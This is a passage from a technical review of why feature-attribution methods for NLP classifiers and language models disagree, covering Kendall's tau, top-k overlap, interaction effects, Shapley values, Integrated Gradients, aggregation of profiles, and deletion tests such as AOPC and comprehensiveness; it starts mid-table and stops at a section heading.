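| was | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 |
| thin | −0.60 | 2 | −0.50 | 3 |
| but | 0.40 | 3 | −0.80 | 1 |
| charming | 0.90 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |

Both methods have "thin", "but" and "charming" as their top three tokens, so the overlap for k = 3 is perfect. The other measures are lower:

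| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap of top 3 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Sign agreement in top 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Rank agreement in top 3 | 0/3 = 0.00 |
| Kendall's tau | (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.60 |

The overlap also depends on k. It is 0 for the top token, 0.5 for the top two and 1 for the top three. Tau falls from 0.33 to 0.07 if the analyst ranks the tokens by their signed scores instead of their absolute scores.

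The difference over "but" probably matters most for error analysis. According to method A, the word pushed the model towards "positive", while according to method B it pushed the model away, so an analyst would draw opposite conclusions about its role even though the overlap is perfect. Tau can also be high despite a serious difference. If two methods only swapped the top two of six tokens, tau would still be 0.87, but an analyst looking for the token most responsible for an error would get a different word from each method.

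### Sentiment and sentence pairs

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five attribution methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values, Grad-SHAP by building on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP by building on DeepLIFT. The paper tested all five methods on a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text token by token in both directions, and on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. DistilBERT is a transformer, like today's large language models.

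Neely and colleagues used five datasets. In SST-2 and IMDb, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In MNLI and SNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and in the Quora dataset, whether two questions are duplicates. They trained three copies of each model, drew 500 test inputs per dataset for each copy, and calculated Kendall's tau over all the tokens.

Across the datasets, the average tau was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and only 0.11 for DistilBERT. These averages leave out Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, because methods that share an algorithm are bound to look more alike. The full correlations, which also appear in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), a longer paper by the same team, give these averages for the remaining eight pairs of methods:

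| Dataset | Input | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | One text | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| IMDb | One text | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| MNLI | Two texts | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Quora | Two texts | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SNLI | Two texts | 0.22 | 0.10 |

For the BiLSTM, the attribution methods agree much less when the input consists of two texts. For DistilBERT, they agree little on any dataset, even film reviews. On SST-2, the tau between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. The tau between the two approximations of Shapley values fell from 0.81 to 0.04, even though both are supposed to estimate the same thing. DistilBERT differs from the single-layer BiLSTM in size, pre-training and architecture, so the experiment can't show which difference causes the lower agreement.

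Neely and colleagues also looked at attention weights, which control how strongly a model draws on each token at a given step and which people sometimes read as importance scores. The average tau between attention and the five attribution methods was 0.18 for the BiLSTM and 0.17 for DistilBERT. On the BiLSTM, this was much lower than the attribution methods' average agreement with one another, but on DistilBERT it was slightly higher.

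A low tau can overstate how different the attributions look to a reader. Neely and colleagues show a film-review sentence for which the average tau across all methods was 0.01, yet the heatmaps look rather similar, and nearly all of them highlight "technically". Tau gives as much weight to the order of two unimportant tokens as to the order of the two most important ones. They give this as one reason not to use agreement as a test of an explanation's quality.

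Comparing only the k highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem but makes the result depend on k. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges how two sentences relate. SHAP and LIME agreed most, especially for small k. Every pair that included gradient × input or Integrated Gradients was among those that agreed least, though their agreement rose with k.

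Kamp and colleagues then let k vary with each profile, counting a token if it scored higher than both neighbours and above the sentence average. This selected an average of 4.5 tokens per input for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. It also raised the agreement of the two weakest methods. For gradient × input, agreement was 0.10 higher than with k fixed at 1, but only 0.01 higher than with k fixed at 5, and no higher than with larger fixed values. Some of the apparent disagreement at small k therefore comes from selecting the same number of tokens from every profile.

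### News topics compared with tabular data

Krishna and colleagues measured agreement on text, tables and images. For text, they trained an LSTM to sort news items into four topics and explained its predictions for 7,600 test items. They used LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length.

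For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1, so on average about one or fewer of the top 11 tokens had the same position in both profiles. Overlap was higher, reaching 0.61 for gradient and gradient × input. Krishna and colleagues describe these disagreements as severe. For comparison, two random rankings of a 44-token text would average an overlap of 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02. The methods share some information, but much too little for an analyst to treat them as interchangeable.

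Over all tokens, Spearman's correlation was 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, and 0.2 to 0.4 between Kernel SHAP and the others. The gradient methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or Kernel SHAP. Kamp and colleagues, however, found that SHAP and LIME agreed most closely, so two methods that agree on one model and task may not agree on another.

The main tabular dataset was COMPAS, which has seven features about each criminal defendant, such as age and number of prior offences. Krishna and colleagues found clear disagreement here too. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. They still found more agreement than on text, and suggest that disagreement may increase with the number of features.

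The comparison between COMPAS and text is less informative than it seems. The COMPAS overlap is between lists of the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the overlap cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71. The text model was also a different kind of network. In a further experiment from the 2024 journal version, agreement did not change drastically between tabular datasets with 7 and 128 features, although LIME and Kernel SHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset. The number of features alone therefore probably doesn't explain the low agreement on text.

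Agreement between methods may also depend on the size of the units they score. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Because the two pairs consist of different methods, the gap can't be attributed to the units alone, but methods might agree more on text if they scored larger pieces of it.

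### Summaries and large language models

Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, compared LIME, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and attention as explanations of summaries written by two transformer models. The models summarized 500 BBC articles and 500 longer articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Aswani and Shetty combined the token scores within each sentence into a single sentence score.

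Sentence-level scores can still disagree considerably. On the BBC articles, attention and DeepLIFT agreed most, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64. LIME had a correlation of only 0.10 with attention and 0.15 with Gradient SHAP. On the longer articles, the correlation between attention and DeepLIFT fell to 0.38, and the highest was 0.44, between attention and Gradient SHAP.

Aswani and Shetty tried to reduce the disagreement by grouping the sentences of each article by meaning and explaining each group separately. On the longer articles, the overlap between the top four sentences from attention and Gradient SHAP doubled from 0.33 to 0.67. They conclude that grouping reduces disagreement, but at least part of the gain occurs because each group has fewer sentences than the article, which makes two lists of four more likely to overlap by chance. In a group of five sentences, random lists would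 have an average overlap of 0.8. Spearman's correlation, which isn't inflated in this way, did not improve overall, and for attention and DeepLIFT on the BBC articles it fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

Evidence on large language models is more limited. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, had two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. They then measured how well each explanation's attribution profile matched the answer's. Over nearly 10,900 questions, the best-matching explanation was the same under LIME and Integrated Gradients only about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected from choosing at random among five explanations. This shows that a conclusion based on one method's profiles may not hold under another, although it does not directly measure whether the methods highlight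 the same tokens.

The choice of similarity measure also affected the results. For the larger model on a set of commonsense questions, the average Spearman correlation between the profiles of the answer and the explanation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. With cosine similarity, which takes the size of the scores into account, the averages were 0.08 with LIME and 0.02 with Integrated Gradients. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which method shows the model to be more consistent, depending on the measure.

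Other recent work on large models is mostly about which method is best. *DMDIntel* (2026) lists the top tokens from SHAP and Integrated Gradients for sample sentences on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. SHAP ranked several of the expected words near the top, while Integrated Gradients often put tokens that looked unimportant first. These are illustrations, so they can't show how often the methods differ. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models and uses faithfulness tests to compare its own methods with five others, including LIME and occlusion.

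### What practitioners do about disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited them through explainability groups and related mailing lists at three American companies, so the participants already used such methods daily.

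In a second study, another 25 people from universities and industry compared explanations of a neural network's predictions on COMPAS. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the defendant for whom the rank correlation was highest, according to the paper's appendix. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

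Participants who saw a disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input only 7.0%. The most common reason (33%) was that one method seemed inherently better, for example because of its theory or newer paper. Other reasons were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition (32%), which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness, and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

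Fourteen participants in the study had met disagreement in their everyday work. Seven of them used a personal rule, such as picking a favourite algorithm or the one with the best-documented software, five had no clear way to decide, and two would use a measure such as faithfulness. The first two groups make up the 86% that Krishna and colleagues highlight. Fourteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but their answers suggest that using several methods does not help much if nobody has decided beforehand what to do when the results conflict.

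Counting disagreements does not show which attribution profile is right, and neither does choosing a favourite method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also objects that many published comparisons pair methods that compute different quantities.

### Agreement on wrong predictions

None of these studies reports how well the methods agree on wrong predictions alone, which is what an error analyst needs to know. Krishna and colleagues' news classifier was right 90.67% of the time, so only about 700 of the 7,600 explained predictions were errors, and these had little effect on the averages. Their user study doesn't cover errors either, because they told participants to assume that the prediction was correct.

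Attribution methods may agree less when a model is wrong. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues applied five methods to a medical classifier, and the methods agreed least on a category that the model rarely recognised. However, abstracts in that category may also be harder to explain for other reasons. Comparing right and wrong predictions within the same category would separate these possibilities.

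Some studies examine errors without measuring agreement between methods. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) notes that evaluations usually include only correctly classified texts, and adds 100 misclassified ones from each dataset. Crowd workers scored all the methods worse on these. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies three methods to 60 failures of large language models and compares them by changing the input and observing the output. Admoni and colleagues compared the profiles of an answer and its explanation using only one method, and found similar results for right and wrong answers.

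Researchers could make the missing measurement with the same kind of experiment. DistilBERT was right on about 84% of the SST-2 test set in Neely and colleagues' study, so each sample of 500 reviews should contain around 80 errors. Researchers could calculate tau and the top-k overlap separately for those misclassified reviews and for correctly classified reviews of similar length. They would also have to use every method to explain the same output, either the predicted label or the correct one.

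## Why do the methods disagree, and what does disagreement show?

Attribution methods can disagree about an error even when each follows its formula exactly. They disagree mainly because one word's effect can depend on another word. The additive film-review model had no such interactions, and most methods gave identical scores. A single interaction is enough to make the scores differ, because the methods divide a joint effect among the words differently.

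### An error that depends on two words together

Suppose a reviewer writes "not just bad, a disgrace". The review is negative, but an invented classifier scores it as positive because it reads "not" together with "bad" as praise, as in "not bad at all". The classifier ignores the other words, and its score is

$$f = -2\,x_{\text{bad}} + 3\,x_{\text{not}}\,x_{\text{bad}}$$

The indicators work as in the additive model, and a score above zero again means "positive". With both words present, the score is −2 + 3 = 1, so the model wrongly predicts "positive". The score would be −2 with "bad" alone, and 0 with "not" alone or with neither word.

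**Occlusion** removes one word at a time. Removing "not" lowers the score from 1 to −2, so "not" gets an attribution of 3. Removing "bad" lowers it from 1 to 0, so "bad" gets 1.

**Gradient × input** also gives "not" a score of 3 and "bad" a score of 1. The slope with respect to "not" is $3x_{\text{bad}} = 3$, and the slope with respect to "bad" is $-2 + 3x_{\text{not}} = 1$. Both inputs are 1, so each score equals its slope.

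A word's **Shapley value** is its average contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "not" comes first, it adds 0, and "bad" then adds 1. If "bad" comes first, it adds −2, and "not" then adds 3. The average is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 for "not" and (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 for "bad".

**Integrated Gradients** with a zero baseline follows the straight path on which both indicators rise together from 0 to 1. When both equal $\alpha$, the slopes are $3\alpha$ and $-2 + 3\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ averages 0.5 along the path, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, the same as the Shapley values.

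The methods disagree on whether "bad" pushed the model towards the error or away from it, but none of them is wrong. Occlusion measures the effect of removing "bad" from this particular review. The Shapley value measures what the word adds on average, including the case where "not" is absent and "bad" lowers the score.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* describes such differences by splitting a model's output into each word's independent effect and the effects of interactions between words. Here, "bad" has an independent effect of −2, "not" has none, and their interaction contributes 3. Shapley values give each word half of the interaction. Occlusion gives each word the whole interaction, so its scores add up to 4, although the model's score is 1.

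The paper also proposes three principles for a fair division. Each word should get all of its independent effect, only words that take part in an interaction should share in it, and the shares should add up to the whole interaction. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three, while occlusion violates the last one. But the principles don't determine how large each share should be. For example, a method that gave the whole interaction to "not", leaving "bad" with −2, would also satisfy them.

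*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three measures of a feature's influence. The pure effect is what the feature adds when all others are absent, the partial effect is its Shapley value, and the full effect is what it adds when all others are present. For "bad", these are −2, −0.5 and 1. The paper proves that if two such measures treat absent features the same way, their scores differ by a weighted sum of interaction terms, so they agree when there are no interactions.

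Shapley values and Integrated Gradients match in this example, but they need not match in general. Suppose the interaction were $3\,x_{\text{not}}^2\,x_{\text{bad}}$. Each possible text would keep the same score, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, so the Shapley values would not change. But Integrated Gradients would give 2 to "not" and −1 to "bad", because its path runs through fractional values that no text has.

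### Why no single profile can answer every question

One way to compare the profiles is to treat them as predictions. If the scores are additive contributions, deleting some words should lower the output by the sum of those words' scores.

| Words deleted | Actual fall in the score | Predicted by 3 and 1 | Predicted by 1.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| "bad" | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
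| both | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Occlusion and gradient × input correctly give the effect of each single deletion but not of the double deletion, while the other two methods are correct only for the double deletion. No pair of scores could match all three effects, because the scores would have to be 3 and 1 and also add up to 1.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model to the network. The methods differ in which altered inputs they fit it on (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the fit. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. If the network's input features interact, $d$ is above zero,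 so it makes no sense to look for the best explanation without first choosing a neighbourhood.

In LIME, this choice can change the sign of a word's score. If the linear model includes a constant and gives equal weight to all four versions of the review (both words, each word alone, and neither word), the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, with −0.5 for "bad". As the analyst reduces the weight of the version with neither word, the scores move towards 3 and 1. The score for "bad" therefore changes from negative to positive because of a setting that few readers of a heatmap would think to check.

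Methods also differ in what they substitute for a missing word, which Herbinger and colleagues identify as the second main source of disagreement. Suppose a model's output depends on "Angeles" but not on "Los". A method that replaces missing words without regard to context gives "Los" a score of zero. A method that replaces them with words that are likely given the remaining ones gives "Los" some credit, because "Los" makes "Angeles" likely. Words in a sentence depend on one another, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two approaches agree in general only if the features are independent.

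With models that generate text, even a single method can give conflicting attributions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) considers a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the analyst explains "noir" by scoring every earlier token, Integrated Gradients puts most of the weight on "Le chien est", which the model has just written. If the analyst holds those words fixed and scores only the prompt, "black" gets the highest score.

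Nguyen also measured this on 120 questions with OLMoE, an open model. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, slightly more than the question's 25%. The prompt can still matter when generated tokens receive a high share. Someone who overlooks this while investigating an invented fact in a summary could blame the way the model continues its own text and miss a misleading passage in the source document.

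Neither profile shows the most useful fact about the misread review, which is that the error comes from the combination of the two words. Both rank "not" first, although "not" has no effect on its own. Running the model on all four versions of the review would show the interaction directly.

### Which words the methods highlight in real text

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) looked for patterns in how methods disagree on real sentences. They used a DistilBERT model trained on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people have marked the words that justify each label. They compared LIME, a version of SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, and Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. They took the top four tokens from each profile because people had marked about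 four words per pair.

About 10% of the top tokens from Gradient × input and both versions of Integrated Gradients were punctuation. These three methods also differed from the others in how often their top tokens were stop words (very common words such as "the") or particular parts of speech. Kamp and colleagues put the three in one group, and SHAP, LIME, the plain gradient and the human annotators in another. Of 36 statistical comparisons between the groups, 25 were significant, and there were no significant differences within either group.

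The evidence for two distinct groups of methods is somewhat weaker than it appears from these numbers. Without the human annotators, 18 of 27 comparisons are significant, and 9 of those involve the plain gradient. For punctuation, only the plain gradient differs significantly from the methods in the other group. The version of Integrated Gradients that includes the multiplication, which is closer to the original method, does not differ significantly from SHAP on any of the three measures. The researchers also formed the groups after looking at the data they tested, which makes significant differences easier to find.

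Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the dog", all of which SHAP and LIME had also highlighted. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those cases gradient × input selected the determiner. An analyst who sorted errors by their top tokens could therefore find a problem with nouns or with determiners, depending on the method.

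The researchers doubt that the model itself relies on full stops, because both sentences of a pair normally end with one and full stops therefore can't reveal the label. They suggest that some methods find the approximate location of an important word but miss the exact token. If so, the methods should agree more when researchers compare phrases instead of individual tokens.

### Do larger units bring real agreement?

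To test this, Kamp and colleagues used a parser to divide each text into non-overlapping phrases, or spans, which reduced the average length from 24.4 tokens to 15.3 spans. They counted a span as highlighted if at least one of its tokens was among the top k.

They also let k vary with each profile, using the peak-selecting rule that Kamp and colleagues introduced in 2023. On single tokens, the rule had barely improved on a fixed k of 4. It suits phrases better because it skips a peak's high-scoring neighbours, which spreads the selected tokens across the text.

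Both papers measure agreement between two methods by giving a token 1 if both methods select it and 0.5 if only one does, then averaging over all tokens that at least one method selects. Scores therefore range from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical selections. With k chosen for each input, the average over all pairs of methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, which means that two methods shared, on average, about 22% of the selected tokens and 38% of the selected phrases.

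Any coarser unit would improve agreement somewhat, since two methods that select different tokens can still select the same phrase by chance. Kamp and colleagues provide a way to estimate this effect by randomly shuffling the scores within each profile and measuring how well the shuffled profile agrees with the original.

| Comparison | Tokens | Phrases | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs of methods | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
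| Shuffled profiles, lowest to highest | 0.56–0.60 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.08–0.09 |
| SHAP and LIME | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

Agreement with the shuffled profiles rose as much as agreement between real methods, so the average gain from using phrases is about what chance alone would produce. The paper draws a more favourable conclusion because it compares 0.61 and 0.69 with lower baselines of 0.54 and 0.57. Those baselines were calculated as if every method selected four tokens, but the variable rule selected up to 7.3 on average. For Integrated Gradients without the multiplication, the variable rule raised the number of highlighted phrases from 3.7 to 6.9 per text, which is nearly half of all phrases. This method's agreement with every other method was still below its shuffled baseline.

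Kamp and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that counts only peaks above the average of the positive scores. It selected between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens on average, and no method fell below its baseline. The results under this rule weakly suggest that switching from tokens to phrases improved agreement for the two methods that had agreed least. The highest agreement of gradient × input with any other method rose by 0.07, compared with 0.05 for shuffled scores. For Integrated Gradients without the multiplication, the increases were 0.06 and 0.04.

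These differences are small and do not show that grammar matters. To test whether it does, researchers could cut each text at random points into chunks of the same lengths as the phrases. If agreement rose just as much, the benefit would come from the size of the units.

### Does disagreement show that the methods are unreliable?

Kamp and colleagues (2024) cite the legal error analysis by Bongard and colleagues as an example of how people use attributions. They call the reliability of the methods questionable because profiles from different methods can differ strongly on the same input. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

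1. Every output has one correct attribution profile.
2. Two methods give different profiles for the same output.
3. At least one of them is therefore wrong, and an analyst who can't tell which should not rely on either.

Neely and colleagues question the first premise. A ranking of tokens may capture only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings could be equally defensible. If two words each indicate that one sentence contradicts another, there may be no fact about which matters more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that asking which of two profiles is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. The "not bad" example supports both arguments, because its two profiles differ even though no method is faulty.

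This is a better defence of the methods than of an analyst who cites a single profile as evidence that a word caused an error. That analyst has assumed that the profile gives the only correct account, so if an equally legitimate method gives the word the opposite sign, the analyst can't reply that many profiles are valid. The narrower claim that deleting "bad" from this review lowers the score by 1 remains true whatever the Shapley value is. The disagreement only rules out the claim that "bad" pushed the model towards the error in every sense.

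Some disagreements show that a method has failed. For example, Neely and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between two approximations of Shapley values for DistilBERT on SST-2. They used the padding token as the baseline wherever a method needed one, so the two methods probably weren't measuring different things. At least one was probably a poor approximation, though part of the disagreement could come from unimportant tokens with nearly tied scores.

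Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found evidence of a different failure, in which a method favours certain token positions. They trained BERT and a newer variant, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. An unbiased method should rank each of the 20 positions top equally often, and they measured departures from this on a scale from 0 to 1. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also the most biased.

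That makes an outlier somewhat suspicious, but the pattern partly depends on which methods are compared. A strongly biased method will be the outlier if most of the others spread their top tokens fairly evenly, but if most methods shared a strong bias, the outlier would be the unbiased one.

Testing which profile is more faithful may not settle a disagreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such tests can conflict too, because the general requirement of faithfulness does not specify what an explanation claims or which comparisons are relevant to that claim. In the misread review, a test that deletes one word at a time would favour occlusion, and a test that deletes both words together would favour Shapley values. The analyst therefore has to decide which claim to make before choosing a test.

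Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. This is poor advice for error analysis because it selects for plausible profiles, not faithful ones. Worse, as *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) mentions, someone with an interest in the outcome could pick whichever explanation suits them. For example, a developer could choose the profile that makes an error look like a problem with the data.

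### Why agreement is not proof either

Kamp and colleagues (2024) suggest that agreement between methods can serve as a rough sign of faithfulness, because a result that several independent methods confirm is more likely to be correct. This depends on the methods being independent, and the researchers warn that some are related by design.

Agreement between two methods adds no confirmation when they agree because they handle an interaction in the same way. In the misread review, occlusion and gradient × input agree perfectly that "bad" pushed the model towards the error, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on the opposite. The same can happen with real models. For DistilBERT, Neely and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.55 between Integrated Gradients and the related method Grad-SHAP, far above the average for unrelated methods. A majority vote that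 included both would count much of the same evidence twice.

Methods can also agree because they share a bias. In a second experiment, Kamp, Bakker and Blok trained the two models to recognise whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and every triple appeared in all six orders. Without bias, each sentence position should contain the top token in a third of the texts. For BERT, the methods tended to favour the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts.

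The methods may share a bias toward late tokens, or BERT may rely more on the last sentence, which a faithful method should show. The experiment can't separate these explanations because its measure combines the model's bias with the method's. Replacing the first and last sentences separately with a neutral one would show whether BERT's output depends more on the end of the text.

### Averaging and combining methods

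Some researchers try to remove the disagreement by merging several profiles into one. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, scale each method's profile to the same total and then average the profiles. In a variant, they divide each feature's average by the spread of its scores, so features on which the methods disagree count for less.

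Their argument for averaging starts from a hypothetical true profile $\hat{E}$. If $E_j$ is the profile from method $j$ and $\bar{E}$ is the average profile, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \hat{E}\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{E} - \hat{E}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \bar{E}\rVert^2$$

The left side is the typical error of a single method. The last term can't be negative, so the error of the average is never larger than the typical error. This is correct, but it assumes the premise that Neely and colleagues question. The equation also holds for any $\hat{E}$, including a completely wrong profile, so it gives no reason to think that the average is close to the truth.

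The average can also be worse than the best method. For the misread review, averaging the two profiles gives 2.25 for "not" and 0.25 for "bad". If these values were accurate, the score would fall by 2.25 without "not", by 0.25 without "bad" and by 2.5 without both. The actual falls are 3, 1 and 1, so the average gets all three wrong, while each original profile gets at least one right.

Experiments on image classifiers are more encouraging, though mixed. Rieger and Hansen replaced the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the network's output fell. On five networks, averaging the methods' scores did at least as well as the best single method, clearly beating it on one (81.1 against 77.8) and tying on another. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) instead measured infidelity,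 the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict for a random alteration and the actual change. By this measure, the plain average was worse than the best single method on all five networks they tested.

Decker and colleagues therefore calculate separate weights for each prediction, choosing those that minimise infidelity, instability under small changes to the input, or both. With weights chosen for infidelity alone, the combination had lower infidelity than any individual method on all five networks. On one network, its infidelity was 2.39, compared with 2.60 for the best individual method and 2.66 for the plain average. They chose the weights using 50 random alterations and tested them on 200 new ones. The advantage also held on one network when they altered the images in other ways, so the weights did not work only for the kind of alteration used to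 choose them.

This approach does not need a true profile, because the analyst states what the scores should predict. But choosing the measure then amounts to choosing between the methods. For the misread review, a measure based on deleting single words would put all the weight on occlusion or gradient × input, while one based on deleting both words together would put it all on Shapley values or Integrated Gradients. Decker and colleagues also acknowledge that the combination may still have a weakness that all the methods share.

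Both papers tested only images, so it is unclear how well their results apply to errors in text. Rieger and Hansen kept only positive evidence in their main comparison, and Decker and colleagues use scores scaled between 0 and 1. Combining profiles in this form would hide the disagreement over the sign of "bad", which is what an analyst most needs to resolve.

*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) argues that averaging ranks usually fails to identify why the methods disagree. Herbinger and colleagues address the cause by dividing the inputs into regions where interactions matter less. In the invented classifier, the obvious division is between reviews with and without "not". Adding "bad" always raises the score by 1 in reviews with "not" and always lowers it by 2 in the rest, so all four methods agree on "bad" within each region. The analyst also learns that the effect of "bad" reverses, which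 is the actual fault. Finding such regions for a language model would be much harder, because thousands of words could change one another's effects, and their order matters too.

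## Does a high score mean that the token caused the error?

A high score is a reason to suspect a token, and the most direct test is to delete the token and run the model again. If the error disappears, the token caused it in the sense that the model would have given a different answer without it. Deletion tests check whole attribution profiles this way, by removing or masking the highly scored tokens and measuring how much the output changes. Their main weakness is that a text with words missing is unlike the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone.

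### How a deletion test works

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines two of the usual measures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for text $x$, and let $T_k$ be the top-k tokens. Comprehensiveness is the fall in this probability when the tester deletes the top-k tokens. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those tokens:

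$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T_k)$$

A faithful profile should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the tokens the model relied on should lower its confidence. It should have low sufficiency, because those tokens alone should be enough to produce the prediction.

Both measures depend on k. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids this by deleting the tokens one at a time, starting with the highest score, and averaging the fall over all $n$ steps:

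$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[p(x) - p(x \setminus T_k)\big]$$

*ERASER* uses a shorter version that deletes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. For comparison, it also reports the result for random scores.

The additive film-review model can serve as an example. It wrongly labels "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" as positive, with a probability of 0.82. Occlusion and the gradient norm rank the words differently, so the test deletes them in different orders:

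| Words deleted so far | Occlusion: next word | Probability of "positive" | Gradient norm: next word | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | handsome | 0.29 | handsome | 0.29 |
| 2 | suspense | 0.23 | unfulfilling | 0.52 |
| 3 | drama | 0.20 | but | 0.62 |
| 4 | but | 0.27 | suspense | 0.55 |
| 5 | unfulfilling | 0.50 | drama | 0.50 |

For k = 1, comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.29 = 0.53 for both methods, and deleting "handsome" is enough to correct the error. With "handsome" alone, the probability is 0.92, so sufficiency is −0.10. The AOPC is 0.52 for occlusion and 0.32 for the gradient norm, which does worse because it drops the signs.

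A token can contribute to an error even if deleting it has little effect on the model's output. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", either sentence is enough to show that the review is positive, so a model may give the same answer without "great". If either of two words is enough to produce an error, the error remains when only one is deleted, so a test that deletes single words will miss both.

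### What counts as a good score

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* that even perfect attributions can get a mediocre AOPC score. They compare two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1, so each input's true attribution is its weight. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The AOPC is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies mostly on one input. When they tested real language models on the same dataset, they found that the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

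Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the tokens could achieve for a given model and input, and to rescale the score:

$$\text{normalized AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

For the film review, the lowest possible value is −0.03 and the highest is 0.52, so occlusion gets a normalized score of 1 and the gradient norm gets 0.64. Calculating these limits exactly requires checking every ordering of the tokens. Ten tokens have more than 3.6 million orderings, so Edin and colleagues also offer an approximate search. Normalization makes scores comparable between models and inputs, but it doesn't correct for how strange texts with missing words are, because the limits are calculated from those same texts.

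### The out-of-distribution objection

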